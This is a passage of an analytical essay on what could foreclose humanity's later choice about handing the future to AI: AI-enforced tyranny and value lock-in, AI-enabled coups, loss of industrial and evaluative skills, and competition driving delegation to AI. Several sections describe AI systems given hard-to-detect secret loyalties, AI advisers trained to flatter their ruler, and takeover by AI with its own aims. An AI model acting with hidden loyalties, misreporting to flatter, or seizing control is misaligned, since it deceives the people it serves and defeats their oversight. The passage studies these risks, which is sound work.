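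The ruler's death has been the other great limit on totalitarian rule. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Medicine that stopped ageing would also keep a ruler in place. Caplan wrote in 2008 that Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if doctors could have kept them in peak condition.

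Caplan, however, doubts that better surveillance would make tyranny last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The danger to the system came from secret sceptics inside the party, and cameras would not find them. Caplan worries more about brain scans that could find them, genetic tests that could keep independent-minded people out of the party, and drugs that could make everyone docile.

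MacAskill goes further, arguing that most future minds may be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents or governments may eventually be able to choose children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely approved of him, without needing surveillance or terror. Rulers could also alter themselves. A zealot might make his own faith unshakeable, and others might do the same to prove their loyalty. This would remove Orwell's fourth danger to a regime, that its rulers lose the will to govern.

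AI might also solve Caplan's dilemma about foreign ideas. A closed country falls behind because it has too few free and curious people to invent things. If AI systems did the research, such a country could keep up without sending anyone abroad. If AI also did most of the work, the rulers could become rich while their subjects stayed poor. Foreign examples would matter less too, since the ruler might never need a successor who had seen life abroad.

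That leaves defeat in war, and MacAskill describes two ways this threat could disappear. One power could become so dominant that nobody could challenge it, or defence could become so much easier than attack that no regime could conquer another. He thinks defence might be especially strong between star systems, where whoever settled a system first might keep it indefinitely.

### Values that machines preserve and enforce

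Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, asked how long an institution could last if machines did all the work of running it. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI capable of everything the institution needs done. Their argument has three steps:

1. The institution can store its values without loss. Readers of an old constitution have to guess what its founders meant. A stored mind, either an emulated human brain or a purpose-built AI, can say what the founders would have wanted in cases they never imagined.
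2. AI systems can carry out those values faithfully. Human officials also want status, survival and sex, whereas engineers could in principle build AI systems that want only what the institution wants, and test them in thousands of simulated crises.
3. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its aims for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

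Storage is the easiest part. Replying to a reader named Trammell, Finnveden used a failure rate for ordinary computer memory that gives each bit about a 1 in 67 billion chance of flipping each day. At that rate, a single copy of a bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years unchanged. If the institution keeps five copies of each bit and resets them every day to the majority value, an error occurs only if three copies flip on the same day. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) would then have about a 99.99% chance of surviving a billion years without an error. Keeping five such sets in different places would protect against earthquakes and carelessness, but would take 25 times the original storage. Trammell worried that a civilisation storing so many copies would lose out to others, but Finnveden answered that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would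 need so much protection.

Storing the institution's values is easier than making sure its AI systems keep acting on them, because systems that learn on the job may change their minds, as people do. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that, for any new or important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI, which has had no chance to drift. It could brief several copies in different ways and let them argue. It could also reset its ordinary AI workers often, and take majority votes among many systems so that random changes cancel out. As a last resort, it could stop technological progress altogether or forbid any reasoning that might change its values, which would halt philosophy. Either measure would also end the reflection that waiting is supposed to make possible.

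MacAskill illustrates the same idea with a constitution. An AGI whose goal is to enforce it would control every police and military robot, and the institution would reload the original AGI from time to time to check its successors. He compares this check to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it.

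These claims concern what is feasible. Finnveden and colleagues do not estimate how likely anyone is to build such an institution, and they accept that almost nobody may want one they could not later change. Their conclusion also requires that engineers have learned to align AI, meaning to make it reliably pursue intended goals. An alien civilisation, or the exhaustion of usable resources, would end even a successful institution.

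To argue that a regime could last millions of years, they go through what has destabilised institutions in the past and find a plausible defence against each threat. The estimate could therefore be badly wrong if they missed one. For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk of falling must be about 1 in 1.4 million, more than 70,000 times lower than 5%.

In the comments on their paper, Wei Dai named one threat that error correction cannot stop. If all of the institution's AI systems share a flaw in their reasoning, an argument that exploits it could lead them to betray the founding values while sincerely believing they were serving those values. Dai saw no reliable way to filter out such arguments. He also thought that how much value lock-in would destroy mattered more than whether it was feasible, since a method might work only by throwing away 99% of what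 the future could be worth. Finnveden replied that an institution could be unreasonably conservative and allow no AI to do anything resembling ethics, though he thought this was a bad idea. A ruler who mainly wants to stay in power might do it anyway and not care about the lost value.

### How short rule could become permanent

A dictator would not have to build all of this at the outset. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can at first secure their power for only ten years. They use those ten years to make it very likely that they will stay in power for another twenty, then use the twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

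Suppose the leaders have a 95% chance of staying in power through each stage, the first stage lasts ten years, and each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before. They then have a 70% chance of ruling for 1,270 years (seven stages) and a 42% chance of ruling for 1.3 million years (seventeen stages). If every stage lasted ten years, their chance of ruling for 1,270 years would be about 0.15%. If the stages doubled in length and the risk of losing power also halved with each stage, their chance of ruling forever would be about 90%.

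Whether totalitarian rule can last indefinitely depends on whether rulers can keep making their power more secure, which past rulers could not do. Stalin was more secure in 1950 than in 1930, but he was also older. MacAskill thinks rulers may already be able to reach "escape velocity", the point at which they can keep extending their rule before it ends, because AGI may arrive within the time they can now secure by ordinary means.

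The process doesn't require a tyrant. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have entrenched their values, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds liberal values into institutions that AGI enforces. People could use the same method to entrench a rule that humanity must decide on succession democratically. Finnveden and colleagues include democratic decision-making among the goals that such an institution could preserve.

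MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to shrink by about a third this century. He thinks most of the reduction will come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. A reduction of a third could reflect, for example, a one-in-three chance that this century completely settles how good the future will be, or a certainty that it settles a third of what is still undecided.

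He gives no calculation for the estimate, which covers not just tyranny but also matters such as who receives which star systems and what values people fix in themselves. It is still far more alarming than Caplan's, because it places the critical period within the lives of people now alive.

### Seizing power with AI

It has always taken many people to start and maintain a dictatorship. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, examines how that could change and describes three risk factors.

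The leaders of a government or other institution could replace its staff, such as soldiers who would refuse an illegal order, with AI systems loyal to them personally.

Someone could also give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. An army or a ministry might then adopt systems that appear to serve it but actually serve whoever built them.

Finally, a few people could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities. Senior officials in an AI project or a government might use AI that excels at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking to gain enough power to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

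An AI-enabled coup would differ from earlier coups mainly because it would be harder to reverse. Coups are among the most common ways for regimes to end, partly because the officers who install one leader can install another. Machines that obeyed only the new ruler would let a small group take power and then prevent others from doing the same. MacAskill adds that a burst of technological progress would give leaders respectable reasons for tightening control, such as stopping people from making biological weapons with new tools. Enforcing a worldwide ban on AI could supply a similar reason. A ruler who expected to live for centuries would also have more to gain by holding on to power.

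### What could still bring such a regime down

Dictators are often badly informed. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. Caplan attributes such blunders partly to fear, since an official who reports a looming disaster sounds disloyal. MacAskill expects AI forecasting to make unforced errors much rarer. It would if AI advisers gave the ruler unwelcome news. But a ruler who has them trained for loyalty may get flattery instead, and would have no reason to suspect it until something went badly wrong.

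The members of a ruling group may also turn on one another. A dictator's generals and ministers will realise that he can do without them once the machines obey only him, so they have a strong reason to stop him before that happens. Their best chance comes early, and secrecy would make them miss it. Copying the dictator might not bring peace either, although MacAskill assumes that the copies would cooperate. Copies of Stalin, for example, would all want to be in charge and would trust nobody.

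Rivals are a stronger check, at least for now. In a 2006 paper, Bostrom suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might use it to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough before its inventors could exploit it. MacAskill thinks one country or alliance probably would become far more powerful than the others, because AI that improved itself would turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. The disagreement is about how far a leader could get before rivals caught up. If rivals need a year to copy an advance, the leader's advantage depends on how much AI improves in that year, and nobody knows how fast it would be improving by then.

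If defence were much easier than attack, a tyranny could last within its own borders without ruling the world, while other countries stayed free. Those countries could still decide later whether to hand the future of their own part of the world to AI. But they could not stop the tyrant from starting a handover of his own, and they would need his agreement to make any decision on behalf of humanity.

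The remaining doubt is whether AI staff would stay loyal. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an advanced AI system will do what its owner wants, and without that guarantee the scheme fails. But its failure would not necessarily free anyone. Finnveden and colleagues observe that if people keep building more capable systems without solving this problem, the likely alternative to a stable human institution is permanent rule by AI systems with aims of their own. A ruler's AI systems might also be loyal to the engineers who trained them, in which case the engineers would rule instead.

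Most of these weaknesses would be greatest in a regime's first decades, when it still depended on human generals, could still fall behind a rival and had not yet tested its machines. If it survived that period, the historical rate of 5% a year would be a poor guide to how long it would last.

### What a lasting tyranny does to the option

A stable totalitarian regime would probably preserve the technical capacity for a handover, since it would depend on advanced AI. But it would not meet the other requirements for deciding later. Its subjects could not propose a handover unless the ruler allowed it, no legitimate body would have the power to decide, and the ruler would control the timing.

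A dictator might refuse to hand the future to AI. Bentham's Bulldog wants a successor that is willing to revise its own values, but a dictator has good reason to train that willingness out of every system he owns. His AIs could be extremely intelligent and still be unfit successors, because he would have designed them to agree with him.

He might instead hand power to AI systems that would pursue his aims after he died or lost interest. That would be an AI succession, and he might even have considered it carefully. But humanity would have had no chance to refuse, and the systems might enforce his wishes for as long as the institution lasted. An uploaded Stalin could count as either a human ruler who had stayed on or a digital mind that had replaced one, but the distinction would matter little to the people he ruled.

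MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might give up power or reconsider his values at length, and either could bring the option back. But MacAskill thinks that dictators are less likely to reflect extensively, because they never have to answer an opponent, and that people who seize that much power are more likely than average to be sadists or psychopaths.

Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, so suppose the foreclosed world in the model of waiting is worth −100 instead of 20. With the other inputs unchanged, and with people certain to use the option well if they still have it, waiting beats an immediate handover only if the option has at least a 90% chance of surviving. That allows about a century of waiting if the risk is 0.1% a year, or about two thousand years at Caplan's 0.005%.

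Those figures assume that a bad successor would be merely worthless. If it would be as bad as the tyranny (−100), an immediate handover is worth −40, and the option again needs only a 42% chance of surviving. The prospect of tyranny is therefore a strong reason to hand over early only for someone who thinks lasting human tyranny would be much worse than rule by a bad AI successor and far more likely than Caplan estimated.

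## Losing the technical capacity to build successors

A lasting tyranny would probably keep the technology for a handover but take the decision away from everyone else. Alternatively, people could remain free to choose a successor but no longer know how to build one, or how to tell a fit successor from one that only appears fit.

Humanity could lose the ability to build successors in three ways. Industrial civilization could collapse and never recover. Progress could stop before engineers had learned enough. Or civilization could carry on much as it does now while a few particular skills died with the people who had them.

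Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) uses the term "permanent stagnation" for cases in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest achievable productive power and control over nature. These include a collapse from which humanity never recovers, a plateau far short of maturity, and an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding.

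Bostrom's standard, technological maturity, is much higher than the option of a later handover requires. A civilization could stall far below it and still know enough to build a fit successor. A society could also lose the option by losing particular skills, without stagnating in his sense. For example, it might forget how to test an AI system's motives and still go on to cure ageing and settle Mars.

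### Whether industry would come back

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill is fairly optimistic that humanity would recover from a collapse, by which he means losing the ability to make most industrial technology. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans but did little to slow Europe's technical and economic development, and the population recovered in about two centuries. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed about 140,000 people and destroyed or damaged 90% of the city's buildings, but the population recovered within about a decade. Even a catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people, roughly as many as were alive in 2500 BC, and they would inherit machines, buildings and libraries that nobody had then.

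Neither of these cases tested whether industry could recover. Hiroshima had the rest of Japan to help rebuild it, and the survivors of the plague kept their fields, towns and tools. Eighty million people spread evenly over the world's land would be about one for every two square kilometres, too few in most places to run a steelworks. Survivors would probably develop farming again, since it arose independently in several parts of the world, but the Industrial Revolution happened only once, which is weaker evidence that they could rebuild industry.

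Fuel is the main worry. *Irrecoverable collapse* argues that industrial civilization could not restart along its original path, because people have already burned the most accessible fossil fuels. The paper mentions a secondhand claim that charcoal might replace coal, but leaves open whether that is feasible.

Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilization called *The Knowledge*, gives a more mixed picture. He told 80,000 Hours that the easy oil is gone, but a lot of coal still lies near the surface in places such as China and Russia. Metals might be easier to find than they were originally, since survivors could smelt the steel of fallen skyscrapers even after a thousand years of rust. Heat is harder to replace, because smelting metal and making glass, cement and fertiliser all require high temperatures, and most of that heat comes from fossil fuels. The Long Now Foundation's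 *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* reports Dartnell's answer to whether an industrial civilization could arise without fossil fuels: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult." He thinks the best chance may be to combine wood fuel with renewable energy. Charcoal can be used to make iron, as some Brazilian ironworks still do, and 80 million survivors would have far more forest per person than Britons had in the eighteenth century.

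Survivors would also have written knowledge, although Dartnell thinks today's libraries would be poor guides because their books describe how an industrial economy works but not the steps by which a farming village might develop one. A manual that set out those steps could save centuries. For example, the Romans had glass, and Dartnell thinks they could have built a microscope and discovered germs if someone had told them how.

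To address the fuel problem, MacAskill proposed buying a coal mine and leaving the coal in the ground for whoever might need it. *Should we buy coal mines?*, which is based on about 50 hours of work and conversations with more than ten experts, concludes that the idea might suit donors who would otherwise achieve less.

But even if industry were extremely difficult to rebuild, survivors would have a long time to try. With only a 1% chance per century of industrialising again, they would have a more than 99.99% chance of doing so within 100,000 years. This calculation assumes that each century's chance is independent of the others. If industry is impossible without easy coal, every attempt will fail for the same reason and the collapse will be permanent. Dartnell's answer suggests that missing fuel would slow recovery but probably not prevent it.

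Collapse therefore adds little to the hazard rate, unless it is much more likely than it seems. If the chance of a global collapse is 2% per century and 5% of collapses are permanent, the risk of losing the option this way is about 0.001% a year, a fifth of what Bryan Caplan's estimate implies for lasting tyranny.

### The other inventions a long wait must survive

In the 2023 interview where he worried about a "permafrost", Bostrom also gave Read a reason to want AI early. If advanced synthetic biology arrives first, then molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), and then superintelligence, humanity has to survive three dangerous transitions. If superintelligence arrives first and goes well, he expects it to deal with the dangers of the other two. If each transition had a 10% chance of destroying humanity, the chance of surviving all three would be about 73%, compared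 with 90% for superintelligence alone.

Bostrom admits that the real choice is more complicated, because people need time to prepare for AI. If developing AI last cut its risk from 30% to 5%, humanity's overall chance of survival would be 77%, compared with 70% if AI came first. That chance depends less on the order than on how much safer AI becomes during the wait.

Waiting a thousand years would also expose humanity to technologies that nobody can yet foresee. If one dangerous invention arrived each century, and each had a 2% chance of permanently ending civilization, the chance of lasting the thousand years would be 82%. At 10% each, it would be 35%, below the 42% needed to justify waiting in the model with its original inputs. A ban on advanced AI alone would not stop the other inventions, and it might weaken people's defences against them.

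Bostrom's argument is about when to build superintelligence, though, and a civilization could build it without handing it the future. People who kept such systems under control could use them against engineered diseases and still decide about succession later. The argument is a stronger objection to Anthony Aguirre's plan to prevent the most capable systems from being built than to human control.

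### A shrinking population that runs out of ideas

Progress could also stop without any disaster. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) asked what happens to growth if the population declines permanently. Most earlier growth models had assumed a constant or growing population. But when Jones wrote, women in rich countries were having about 1.7 children on average, and a stable population needs slightly more than two.

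His simplest version makes three assumptions:

1. Income per person depends on the stock of knowledge, which everyone can use at once.
2. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the number of people, because people discover things as they work.
3. The population shrinks at a constant rate η.

The growth rate of knowledge then falls along with the population. If it is g today, it will be g·e^(−ηt) in t years. Adding up all the growth that remains gives g/η, so knowledge levels off at a fixed multiple of what it is now:

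final knowledge = present knowledge × e^(g/η)

Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. Living standards stop rising while the population dwindles towards nothing.

In this version, new ideas are as easy to find in the future as they are now. Research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggests that they are becoming harder to find, so Jones adds a term that slows growth as knowledge accumulates:

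final knowledge = present knowledge × (1 + βg/λη)^(1/β)

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is less than 1 if additional people partly duplicate one another's work. Jones uses two pairs of estimates based on Bloom's research, β = 3 with λ = 1 and β = 2 with λ = 0.75. Applied to three sets of growth rates, the two formulas give the following ceilings, as multiples of present knowledge:

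| Knowledge growth now | Population decline | Ideas stay as easy to find | Ideas get harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 1% a year | 2.7 | 1.6 to 1.9 |
| 2% a year | 1% a year | 7.4 | 1.9 to 2.5 |
| 2% a year | 0.5% a year | 55 | 2.4 to 3.4 |

Only the first row uses Jones's own inputs. The figure of 55 depends almost entirely on ideas staying easy to find. If they become harder to find, even slow population decline caps human knowledge at about three times today's level.

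That may still be enough to build successors. The lowest ceiling in the table equals 46 more years of growth at 1% a year, and the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 assumes that engineers could otherwise build it in much less time. Learning whether a successor is fit may take longer, since it depends on progress in fields such as the study of consciousness, which economists' productivity measures hardly capture. A small population might also have too few people to staff the industries it inherited, however much it knew. A population of eight billion that shrank by 1% a year would fall to about 54 million after 500 years.

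In a fuller version of the model, people choose how many children to have, and a government can encourage larger families. If it acts early, population and knowledge can both grow forever. But once productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to an Empty Planet, because new ideas add so little to the large stock of knowledge each person already has. Jones calls this a trap, but it applies only to a government that weighs children the way his model does. A generation that wanted more researchers to study AI succession could still choose to raise them.

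Jones says his results are not a forecast. Groups with high birth rates could eventually reverse the population decline, as Robin Hanson expects the Amish to do. AI could also produce enough new ideas for living standards to keep rising while the population falls. In the simplest version of the model, a fixed number of AI researchers would keep knowledge growing at a steady rate forever. If ideas get harder to find, growth would slow, but knowledge would still grow without limit. Stagnation therefore mainly threatens a civilization that refuses to use AI researchers or can't build them. A permanent ban on advanced AI would bring back the Empty Planet outcome, and a very long ban could have much the same effect.

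The model also assumes that society never loses knowledge. Jones points out that fundamental ideas have disappeared with some civilizations, and that if knowledge decayed at a constant rate, living standards would fall.

### Skills that live in people

Some knowledge disappears even when the documents survive. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by practice and from one another but cannot fully write down, such as how to judge when to trust a computer simulation. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether humanity could forget how to make an atomic bomb. They interviewed weapons designers and studied how the bomb had spread from one country to the next.

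By 1945, spies had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but it did not test a copy until 1949. Britain, whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, did not test a bomb until 1952. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no replacements, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important but limited sense. Later builders would have to reinvent much of the craft, although they would know that a bomb was possible and would probably have better computers and machine tools.

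The United States soon had to relearn how to make Fogbank, the code name of a secret material in some American warheads. A plant in Tennessee had made it until 1989. When the government decided to refurbish the warheads about a decade later, it had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had left. Engineers built a new facility and followed the records, but the material came out wrong. They eventually discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern purification removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered. By the time the US Government Accountability Office reported the delays in 2009, engineers had learned to make Fogbank again.

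The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, offered a model of how a whole society could lose skills. Everyone in a group of N people tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original by about α, but they vary by an amount β, and occasionally someone does better. A large group has more of these lucky copies. The average skill changes in each generation by

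−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

so it improves only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is nine times β, the group needs about 4,550 people. If the skill is so hard to copy that α is eighteen times β, it needs about 37 million.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found that people there once made bone tools and ate fish, but later stopped. He argued that the island's population of a few thousand was too small to maintain its more complex skills. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Krist Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) disputed both the model's account of how people learn and the evidence that larger populations had more complex tools. Other critics think the Tasmanians stopped fishing because they had better sources of food. Robert Boyd has doubts about population and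 modern innovation, but in 2010 he and Michelle Kline found that larger Pacific island populations had more kinds of fishing tools. The question remains open, and Tasmania is weak evidence for losses in a world of schools and printed books. Jones cites the economist Michael Kremer, who thought such losses probably mattered little for the world as a whole.

Technical capacity is easier to preserve in AI research than in bomb-making in one respect: a computer can copy a trained model without error, including everything it has learned that nobody can write down. A future civilization could therefore inherit working systems as well as descriptions of them. It would inherit less of the builders' judgement, such as which test results to distrust. Few people have that judgement, and a lasting ban would scatter them.

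### A few factories

Stored models cannot run without chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine has about 100,000 parts, many from suppliers with few or no rivals. By most estimates, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. A war over Taiwan could stop most production of these chips almost at once, and the chips already in data centres would wear out or become obsolete within years.

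In an otherwise healthy world, this would be a long delay. Factories in many countries make older chips, which could still be used to train AI systems more slowly. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which had not yet made working chips. Governments with enough money can evidently begin to copy even this technology. The prototype also supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's point, because China hired people who already had the skill. After a collapse, advanced chips would probably be among the last things to return, because making them depends on many other industries.

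### Losing the ability to judge a successor

A civilization could lose the ability to assess what it had built, even if it kept its chips, models and engineers. Recent studies suggest that people who rely on AI can lose skills or fail to learn them.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found such growths fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients over only a few months, so part of the drop may come from changes in who was examined or how busy the clinics were.

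Two experiments provide stronger evidence about learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gave Turkish secondary-school pupils a chatbot for practising mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary version did 48% better in practice than pupils without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints and withheld answers largely avoided this harm. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write the code.

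The people in these studies weren't judging an AI system's motives, and the studies didn't measure effects over decades. But finding errors in someone else's work is closer to assessing a successor than writing code is, and it was the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. How people used the AI made a large difference, which suggests that a society could protect the skill if it tried.

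Humanity might not know that it needed to rebuild this capacity. Fogbank's engineers discovered their problem because the material came out wrong. But if human assessors slowly became worse at judging AI systems and took more of their conclusions from AI tools, their reports might look better every year. Such tools could also make assessors far more capable, but relying on them becomes dangerous when people have no other way to check the tools' output.

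### Which losses would be permanent

| Loss | How long it would probably last | What could make it permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of industry | Centuries or longer | An obstacle that survivors could never overcome, or extinction before they recovered |
| End of new ideas | Until birth rates rise or AI does the research | A lasting refusal to use AI researchers |
| A particular engineering skill | Years or decades | Collapse of the industries that support it |
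| Advanced chip production | Years, perhaps two decades | The same |
| Ability to judge a successor | Unknown | A handover to a bad successor before anyone noticed |

Most of these losses are delays, but a delay of several centuries can change who decides. The people who rebuilt industry after a collapse might have institutions and beliefs very different from today's, and they might restart AI research under the same pressures that worry people now.

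Losing the ability to judge is the only one of these losses that could lead directly to a mistaken handover. In the model of waiting, if the chance of accepting a good successor fell from 0.9 to 0.6 and the chance of accepting a bad one rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the value of waiting would fall from 40.2 to 26. Waiting would then be worth less than handing over at once, which is worth 30, even if the option were certain to survive. Retraining could restore the original chances within a generation, if nobody had handed over in the meantime.

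## Competition that forces a handover nobody chose

Unlike the other four threats, competition does lead to a handover, but people lose the chance to decide when it happens, on what terms and to which AI systems. Companies, armies and governments that let AI systems make decisions would outgrow or defeat those that did not, until AI systems that nobody had assessed for fitness to rule were making the decisions that shape the future.

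How much people would lose from a forced handover depends on how likely the winning successor is to be good. In the model of waiting, if a successor produced by competition has the same 30% chance of being good as one chosen today, a forced handover is worth 30, the same as handing over at once, so people lose nothing by waiting. If competition favours bad successors and the chance falls to 10%, a forced handover is worth only 10. Waiting is then better than handing over at once only if the option to decide later has at least a 59% chance of surviving. At a hazard of 1% a year, that limits the wait to 53 years.

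### What makes a future evolutionary

Assadi calls a future evolutionary, rather than chosen, if competition makes the world persistently and significantly different from what the people in power would have picked before the competition began. Such a future may be good or bad. A compromise that leaves every side somewhat dissatisfied still counts as chosen, because the sides could have bargained their way to it. Elections and markets do not make a future evolutionary if somebody set them up for a purpose. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he adds that approval afterwards does not make a future chosen, since the inhabitants of almost any future will probably think it reasonable.

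Farming fits this definition. It yields more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers for territory. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer. Yet early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since nobody was in a position to decide on it. He admits that no accounts survive from hunter-gatherers explaining why they gave in, so this is only a plausible reconstruction.

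Something similar could happen among digital minds. Software is easy to copy and edit, so minds that worked harder, or feared failure more, could multiply while others dwindled. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds might no longer be conscious, if consciousness did not help them compete. Stopping the competition later would not restore the original choice, because competition would already have shaped the minds that then chose the future.

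Modern life seems to contradict this. Rich countries restrict nuclear power and have few children, and no rival has displaced them. Assadi thinks this freedom may be temporary. Economic growth currently outpaces population growth, which leaves people far above subsistence and able to afford costly preferences. Technology also changes so fast that a winning practice rarely has time to spread everywhere before circumstances change. But rapid change might not protect people from AI succession, because delegating decisions to AI could be an advantage at every later level of technology.

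### Three conditions that could stop it

Assadi identifies three conditions that could hold competition back, and finds it hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of them.

A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage but lead to an outcome nobody wants. No state has ever ruled the whole world, but countries might form a world government by agreement, or one country might conquer the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. China and the United States each have roughly 15% now, and a similar acceleration in growth might raise one of them to 95%. Even a world government that lasted a million years before breaking up would cover only a small part of the future.

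With strong multilateral coordination, rivals would agree to hold back and keep to the agreement without a ruler above them. In the 1970s the licensed fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, moved along one spot each day and policed the scheme themselves. Governments did something similar when they limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Agreement is harder when a side cannot reveal its strength without weakening itself, or when nothing stops the stronger side from demanding more later. The United States, for example, might struggle to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without showing an enemy how to destroy them. Two AI companies that agreed to go slowly would have a similar problem, because each would need to inspect the other's laboratory without learning its secrets.

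A strong defensive advantage would let a group ignore its rivals. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for as long as farmers could not reach them by ship. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and its artillery aimed at Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would. A country that refused to delegate to AI might likewise fall far behind and stay independent, as long as nobody found a way past its defences. A company has no such protection, because its customers can switch to its rivals.

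If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

Assadi offers no figures of his own. Someone who put these probabilities at 70%, 60% and 60% would have to accept a chance of at least 25%. Someone equally confident at each step would have to be about 79% sure that each condition holds, even after learning that the earlier ones had failed, to bring the minimum below 1%. The formula assumes that humanity does not first go extinct or lose control to hostile AI systems.

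It also leaves out timing, which matters for AI succession because a world government formed in 2300 would come too late if AI systems had taken over most decisions by 2100. No world government exists today, no international agreement limits how much anyone may delegate to AI, and nuclear deterrence protects only some states.

### How a small advantage spreads

Suppose that organisations which let AI systems make their decisions account for 1% of the economy, and that they grow faster than the rest by a rate d. The ratio of their size to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and is e^(d·t) times as large after t years, so they reach half of the economy after

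t = ln(99) / d

| Extra growth per year | Years from 1% to half | Years from 1% to nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 230 | 340 |
| 10% | 46 | 68 |
| 50% | 9 | 14 |

The starting share matters less than the growth advantage. If the delegating organisations began with 0.1% of the economy instead of 1%, reaching half would take 23 years longer with a 10% advantage and less than five years longer with a 50% advantage. The rest of the economy need not shrink for this to happen. Organisations that refused to delegate but still grew by 2% a year would be two and a half times as large after 46 years, but their share of the economy would have fallen to half.

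Nobody in this example has to favour a handover, and 99% of organisations could oppose it at the start. Real organisations would also copy successful rivals, which would shorten these times, but governments could lengthen them by taxing or restricting delegation. The advantage might shrink once AI systems had taken over the decisions they are best at.

Armies might hand decisions to AI faster than companies, because a single defeat can settle a war. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the argument that an army must let AI make decisions about war because its enemy may be doing so, and warns that vendors of these tools may exaggerate the threat. If they do, fear of a rival could force a handover even when the rival had delegated nothing.

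### How institutions stop needing people

The selection example leaves out what happens to people inside the institutions that win. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. Votes, strikes and boycotts help, but this dependence matters more, and nobody has seen how institutions behave without it. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence as the dependence disappears. It can happen even if no AI system plots against anyone and each does exactly what its owner asks.

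Wages make up about 60% of American national income and consumer spending about 70%, so firms mostly produce what people want and pay people to produce it. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, most income would no longer go to workers. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from earlier research, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete, so early wage growth would not show that wages will hold up. Firms and students might also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would speed up the replacement.

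People might still live well on dividends or state payments while AI systems made a growing share of economic decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford necessities, even in a rich economy.

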